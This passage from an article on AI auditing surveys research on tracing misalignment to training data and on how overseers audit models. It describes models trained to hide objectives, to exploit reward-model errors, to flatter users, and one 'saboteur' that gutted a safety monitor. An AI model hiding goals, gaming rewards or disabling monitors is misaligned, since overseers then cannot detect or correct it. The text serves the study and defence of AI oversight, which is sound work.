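Each v is a fixed list of numbers that defines one feature, each a measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, an auditor reads the training texts in which it is most active. The auditor still learns from examples, but the software chooses them by how active one feature is in them instead of by overall similarity.

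The only member of Team 1 who worked on the problem gave the model the sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features were active. One was most active in the documents about reward models. However, semantic search with the same sentence, which doesn't use the audited model, ranks a revealing document 20th. Marks and colleagues accept that this weakens the case that the team needed the features.

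Features have a clearer advantage when the auditor starts from a demonstration. In a later test with a million features, a feature for reward-model errors was the 18th most active on the omelette recipe and the 51st most active on a poem with the extra verse. An auditor who checked the top 60 would have seen it in both cases. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who did not might have passed over it.

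They also measured which features affected the model's answer. The method changes the activity a of one feature and compares the probability of an answer C:

effect = log P(C | activity (1 + α)·a) − log P(C | activity (1 − α)·a)

With α at 4, the software compares the feature at five times its usual activity with the feature at minus three times. When features were ranked by the size of the difference, one for reward-model errors came fifth for the chocolate in the omelette and eighth for the extra verse. The difference often had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected, and they chose the settings after seeing the results, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

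Marks and colleagues regard this as training data attribution in two steps, first from the behaviour to a feature and then from the feature to the training texts that activate it most. This is how the method can connect a recipe to a research paper. The second step gives weaker evidence than an influence score aims to provide, because a text can activate a feature without having contributed to it. In this case, the training run without the documents showed separately that they mattered.

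In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a similar link in another model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on the same documents and taught it to hide the objective so well that simple questioning methods almost never revealed it. Of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one was active both when the model exploited an error and in the documents that described the errors. This was a stronger test in one respect, because the autoencoder had not been trained on the documents. But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly in technical and scientific texts, including chemistry. An auditor could easily have dismissed it, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game to test whether auditors would.

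### Tracing misalignment with influence scores

In principle, influence functions do not depend on resemblance. Researchers have applied them to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model broadly misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after being trained on insecure code.

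*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* measured how much individual examples contribute. After training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, a language model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time to questions on many subjects. The researchers scored each piece of advice by its influence on such answers, removed a fifth of the data, and trained the model again:

- Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%.
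- Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.
- Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

The researchers averaged over 12 training runs for each choice, so these effects are probably real. The scores therefore did identify data that mattered, even though influence estimates for deep networks contain errors. But the model was still badly misaligned when trained without the most influential fifth of the data, so an auditor who deleted those examples and approved the retrained model would have made a serious mistake.

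The most influential examples also differed between models. For advice about cars, the scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from repeated training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A list of dangerous examples for one model may therefore be a poor way to predict which examples are dangerous for another.

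Ordinary influence scores are also difficult to use because each starts from one particular answer, which contains much besides the misalignment. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When they grouped the influential training data by subject, ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while their method pointed to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

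The method replaces the answer with a concept, such as "evil", which the researchers represent as a direction v in the model's internal representation. If a(t) is how active that direction is on the test text t, the influence of a training text z on the concept is

influence(z, v) = −∇a(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the usual influence formula with a(t) in place of the loss on t. A positive value means that giving the training example z more weight would make the concept more active. In tests on four datasets that mixed harmless and misaligned examples, the method was better than ordinary influence functions at finding data whose removal reduced misalignment.

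Kowal and colleagues also tried a much simpler version, which only measures how active the direction is on each training text. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. They tested it on real conversations that people had written to train chatbots. Training on all of them raised a model's score for conversational ability from 38 to 67, but it also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the simple method ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. However, the method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked very different from the trait, such as when faulty solutions to maths problems made a model more "evil".

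Both versions require someone to choose the concept first. An auditor who looks for data that promote "evil" may find them, but might never think to look for data that promote pleasing a reward model. Adebayo and colleagues found the same limit with hospital tags, except that the auditor there had to suspect a mark on an X-ray instead of a trait.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers, so the relevant training data are answers it wrote. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether attribution methods can find the answers from which a model learned a behaviour.

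Nautiyal gave a small language model extra reward for using a nonsense word in some of its answers early in training. The model learned to produce the word whenever another nonsense word appeared in a prompt. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference. The behaviour therefore had a definite cause for the attribution methods to find.

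About 40% of the answers the methods picked had received the extra reward, compared with about 9% of random picks. This initially suggested that the methods could find the misaligned objective, but a ranking based only on gradient size, without regard to the behaviour, did about as well.

| Training run | Best attribution method | Gradient size only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 42.2% | 9.4% |
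| 2 | 39.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 38.5% | 8.6% |

This happened because the training algorithm compared the rewards of several answers that the model wrote to each prompt. If all the answers received the same reward, the gradient was zero and the model learned nothing from them. The extra reward made the answers' rewards differ, which produced large gradients. The methods found the training steps at which the model learned something, but they could not tell which answers within those steps were responsible.

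Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. Nautiyal measured how often the main method ranked an answer with the nonsense word above one without it, after adjusting for the answers' fluency. Guessing would give 50%, and the three runs gave 49%, 62% and 63%. When the model from the second run wrote new answers, the result fell from 62% to 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

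Looking only at the gradient for the nonsense word was more promising, since it pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. This resembles Jain and colleagues' success with short stretches of text. But an objective such as pleasing a reward model affects whole answers and has no single word to look for. The experiment used only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so attribution may work better in larger ones.

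### What a person can learn from the data

When software finds the right data, a person still has to understand them. This was easy in the auditing game because the documents explained the errors in plain English. People can also recognise some faults in data without such explanations. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to flag 100 suspicious cases in a real dataset for training reward models. Each case consisted of two answers and a label marking one as better. People who checked the cases found that 47 of the labels were wrong.

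These people had a relatively simple task because they could check each label separately, without needing to find what the cases had in common. Min and colleagues had also decided in advance which faults to look for. For example, to find labels that favoured long answers regardless of quality, they compared the training data with a set of cases where the better answer was short.

The effects of bad advice are harder to understand, because all of it is visibly bad and the researchers could not explain why some of it did more harm. They also trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice. An automatic filter for harmful text separated the two almost perfectly, much better than the influence scores did. Even so, filtering the data by influence changed the rate of misalignment at least as much as filtering by harmfulness. Evidently, how much a text misaligns a model depends on more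 than how harmful it looks.

Kowal and colleagues are sceptical of the usual practice of reading the top few examples to see what they share. They warn that people interpret the same examples differently, miss patterns, and tend to find what they expect, so they group the influential data by features instead.

In subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, the data contain nothing for a person to recognise. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it works:

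1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves wolves.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. An auditor who asked for the training data behind this preference would see lists such as "412, 533, 654". Even a perfect attribution method would show only such lists, because they are the true cause. The preference seems to be transmitted by particular numbers where the teacher and the student would have chosen differently, and a person can't spot these by reading the lists.

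However, the effect is fragile. It occurred when the researchers used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of additional parameters, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It was also weak when the set of added parameters was too small or too large. In the wolf experiment, the effect depended on giving the student the same opening instructions in training and testing. With no instructions in the test, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. It is therefore better evidence that data can have effects nobody can detect by reading it than that real misaligned objectives often arise this way.

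### From the data to a verdict on the model

An auditor who understands the content of the training data may still misjudge its effect on the model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training data that teach false facts. Only one of them made the model misaligned, but two automatic screens for harmful content rated both as harmless, flagging at most 2.25% of the examples in any dataset. The same screens flagged 76% and 96% of the examples in a dataset of bad medical advice. The two kinds of data differed in wording, but not in a way that indicated which one was dangerous. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

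The most direct test of whether a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its training data used AI systems as readers. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the readers a description of a model and 100 examples from a dataset, then asked how likely training on the dataset was to make a particular fault, such as flattery or deception, more common. A reader's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the fault increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing would score 50%, and the 17 leading AI models tested scored between 48% and 65%.

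A system built for the task scored 80%. One AI system reads the training examples, and another rates how consistently they push a model towards the fault and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A statistical model then combines these two ratings with how often the fault appeared after other training runs and how often the model showed it before training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, scored 78.5% when the researchers gave it the same four numbers, so most of the improvement came from the additional information. People might do better or worse than the AI readers, but they would also lack that information if they saw only examples.

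All three teams with training data in the auditing game judged the model correctly. They could hardly have done so by luck, because they had to name nearly all of the 52 behaviours. But their instructions told them to look for concerning behaviour, and they had no sound model for comparison, so the game cannot show how often auditors with training data would accuse a sound model.

The training procedure shows how this could happen. After the first step, the model had been trained on all the documents about reward models but exploited the errors no more often than the original Claude did. A search of the training data would have found the same documents in the same positions for this version as for the final one, because the search doesn't use the model. An auditor who took those documents as proof of a hidden objective would have been right about the final version but wrong about this one.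 To tell the two apart, the auditor would have had to examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether it included chocolate in an omelette recipe.

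## How oversight tools should use and test examples

Researchers have mostly developed training data attribution methods, which trace a model's outputs to its training data, without asking the people who might use them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Elisa Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build or use machine-learning systems in fields such as medicine, human resources and self-driving cars. (Elisa Nguyen is not the Nguyen of the bird and dog experiments.) None of the ten was familiar with training data attribution or used it.

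The four users had little time to look at training data. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's to judge how far to trust a prediction, but called looking into the data a "luxury" and back-and-forth exchanges with the system "absolutely unrealistic". The doctor also complained that a heatmap might highlight part of a lung without showing why the model had diagnosed collapsed lung tissue rather than fluid around the lung. A contrast example might show this.

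The six developers spent much of their time on data and blamed it for most faults. Some wanted help finding bad data, while others wanted cases similar to the one that had gone wrong. One doubted that a single case from a large dataset would be informative and preferred relevant data at the "collection level". The same developer used explanations to win over customers, a use that worries sceptics.

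In a follow-up survey for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues asked 31 people with experience of building models to imagine debugging a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app. Each app had made one error, and participants adjusted a tool that showed the training cases most relevant to that error. They chose to see ten cases in 39 of 61 responses (64%) and never chose to see only one. They disagreed about how to rank the cases. In 39% of responses they chose to rank cases by the effect of giving them more weight in training, in 38% by the effect of removing them, and in 23% by the effect of changing their labels.

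The tool could show at most ten cases, so many participants may simply have wanted as many as possible. They often had a theory about the error, for example that the photographs were not varied enough, and wanted a group of cases to check it. This fits the conditional view, but everyone in the survey knew the model had made a mistake. The survey also measured what people want, which may not be what helps them most. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment preferred the explanation that helped them less.

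### Choosing and arranging the cases

Who picks the cases an overseer examines probably matters most. An engineer who picks X-rays at random may never see one with a hospital's tag, however good the examples are. Software could instead show the overseer every case the model gets wrong, and cases where a common feature and the correct label disagree, such as huskies on snow. People who know the field should add cases too, because developers may not recognise a suspicious one. As one developer told Nguyen and colleagues, "I cannot know if the model is doing the correct thing". This advice is an inference, since no experiment seems to have compared people who picked their own cases with people who received them from software.

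The 2023 bird experiment supports using contrast examples to catch wrong answers, if more false alarms are acceptable. Their value for catching wrong reasons is still an inference. An overseer who sees the five nearest wolves and the five nearest huskies, all on snow, does not know how unusual those huskies are. A third row of five random huskies from the training data would show this without anyone having to think of snow, because so few huskies are on snow that usually none of the five would be. The nearest huskies would look different from the random ones if the model relies on snow, and would usually look like them if the model is sound.

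Experiments also support marking the features that make the examples relevant, though the evidence comes mainly from nine students who knew they were looking for planted words. Marks do not help with faults that have no location, such as image compression.

Showing more neighbours would not help much. For a wolf on snow, ten neighbours instead of five would raise the chance of seeing an exception, such as a husky on snow, from about 10% to 18%. Grouping the test cases seems more promising, though apparently nobody has tested whether it helps people find faults. Some survey participants wanted to see similar errors together, because one error may be part of a larger problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest groups that make sense to users, for instance by true or predicted class. For the developer's 400 new pictures, however, grouping by class would produce one group of wolves on snow and one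 of huskies on grass, as it would for a sound model. To reveal the model's reliance on snow, the software would have to group cases by the model's internal representation and include some that break the pattern.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A tool can also make overseers commit to their own judgement before it reveals the model's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They list cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, among the methods that helped, and explanations by example among those that had no effect. However, they cite only one experiment on cognitive forcing and three on examples to support this.

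In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their mind. This is not evidence that answering first improves decisions, because researchers need the first answer to measure the effect of the advice. It lets them calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

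relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

Suppose a radiologist initially misjudges 20 scans that the model gets right, then adopts the model's answer for 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. On ten other scans she is initially right and the model is wrong, but she keeps her answer on only four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. She usually takes correct advice but often follows incorrect advice too. Older measures count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance), regardless of their initial answers.

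None of these measures can show whether an overseer has noticed that a model gives correct answers for the wrong reason. The snow detector is right about all 400 new pictures, so overseers have no wrong advice to reject. An overseer who accepts every answer would get a perfect score on every measure that researchers could still calculate.

It would make more sense for this overseer to write down what a sound model should rely on, and to predict its answer for a husky on snow, before looking at the examples. Judging the label first would not help, because the overseer would say "wolf" and the model would agree. This suggestion to predict first is a reasonable inference, but the experiments in the review do not test it.

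### A test before anyone relies on the tool

To find out whether a tool helps people catch wrong reasons, its developers should have overseers judge whole models and not only single answers. A convincing test would have five steps:

1. Train models with planted faults, such as shortcuts, unfair treatment of a group and misaligned objectives. Check that each model really relies on its fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their "spurious score".
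2. Add as many sound models. Some of them should have suspicious training data that did not affect their behaviour, because an overseer who rejects every model with odd data will then raise false alarms.
3. Randomly divide the overseers into three groups. Everyone sees the models' outputs. One group sees nothing else, another also sees the tool's examples, and the last can search the training data with an ordinary search box.
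4. Tell the overseers that some models may be unfit for use, but not which ones, how many, or what might be wrong.
5. Ask them to approve or reject each model, rate their confidence, and name any fault they found.

The group with the search box matters because one team in the 2025 auditing game found the revealing documents using only keyword search. If people do as well with a search box as with the tool, they do not need the tool's more complicated way of picking examples. Asking overseers to name the fault separates those who found it from those who rejected the model on a vague suspicion.

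Such a test needs more people than many of the studies on this question had. Suppose that 40% of overseers reject a given faulty model when they see only its outputs, and that the developers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.6. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 94.1, or about 95 people per group and 285 across the three groups. Comparing the tool with both alternatives takes two tests, which increases the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 115 per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 40% to 50%, would take about 385 per group even without the correction.

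A rise from 40% to 60% in the share of flawed models that overseers catch is not enough to show that a tool helps them tell flawed models from sound ones. If they wrongly reject 20% of sound models both with and without the tool, their d′, which measures this ability, rises from 0.6 to 1.1. If the tool also raises wrong rejections from 20% to 38%, d′ stays at about 0.6, and the tool has only made overseers more suspicious.

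The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, so researchers can recruit this many people. But 20 of the 22 experiments relied on novices, who may use examples differently from a radiologist or a professional auditor. Hundreds of professionals would be much harder to find, and none of them could audit the same model again after learning its fault.

### When an AI agent does the auditing

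An AI agent can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught half the models the behaviour with example conversations and the other half with documents that described it, then trained all of them not to admit it. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each audit, it questioned a model, with or without an additional tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

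| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting the model, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with varied inputs written by a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations that another auditing program had selected | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal representation meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

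The agent gained nothing from the unusual prompts when it had to write the inputs itself, but did much better when a helper model wrote them. This result is the best experimental support for letting software pick the test cases, although the overseer was not a person.

Tools that found relevant evidence often failed to improve the audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons. The agent often left tools unused. In two-thirds of the audits that offered one of the prompting methods, it never tried that method. Some tools distracted the agent, and after reading the summaries it questioned the model only about a third as often. The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads internal features pointed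 to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

People had similar difficulty with influential examples that carried a planted tag or word. Developers therefore need to do more than check that a tool's output contains the fault, because an overseer, human or not, may still fail to recognise it.

None of the tools searched the training data or showed the agent examples from it, so AuditBench provides no direct evidence on explanations by example. Some of the best tools still recovered part of what the data contained. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When a tool made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked there, like those in its training conversations. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies.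 With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of a model trained on conversations and 15 of 16 audits of one trained on documents.

The success rates also depended on how the researchers trained the models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A test with only one kind of planted fault could therefore make a tool look much better than it is. AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

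An experiment at Anthropic did include sound models, and it gives some idea of what human overseers still need to do. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not saboteurs. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models and wrote a report on each one. Its reports and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then read some of the highest-scoring conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs.

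The agent had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but its averages and overall reports obscured them. The researcher contributed by reading particular cases and recognising what they meant. These were examples of the models' behaviour, not of their training data, and the sabotage was blatant. In one conversation, a model "repaired" a safety monitor by deleting everything the monitor was supposed to look for. A person would have much more trouble recognising a fault in subtler cases, and Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that hide their sabotage.

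### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems whether or not such tools work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

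The article does not require any particular kind of explanation, by example or otherwise. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account when interpreting an output. Examples could be such a tool, but they could also worsen automation bias, as ordinary neighbours may have done in the 2022 bird experiment.

Requiring only that overseers be aware of the bias also sets a low bar. A warning on the screen might make them reject more outputs without making them better at choosing which ones to reject. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, a warning did little for participants who saw influential examples. A test that included sound models would be much better evidence that people can oversee a system effectively, although the article does not recommend one.

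When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum.) If each would confirm a wrong match 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm it 49% of the time. If both look at the same reassuring examples, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could approach 70%. Showing the examples to only one of them would therefore be sensible, though this too is an inference.

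These duties do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who can get a loan. For high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that wants to show its staff similar applicants therefore has about a year to find out whether this helps them notice a model that treats people like Ines unfairly.
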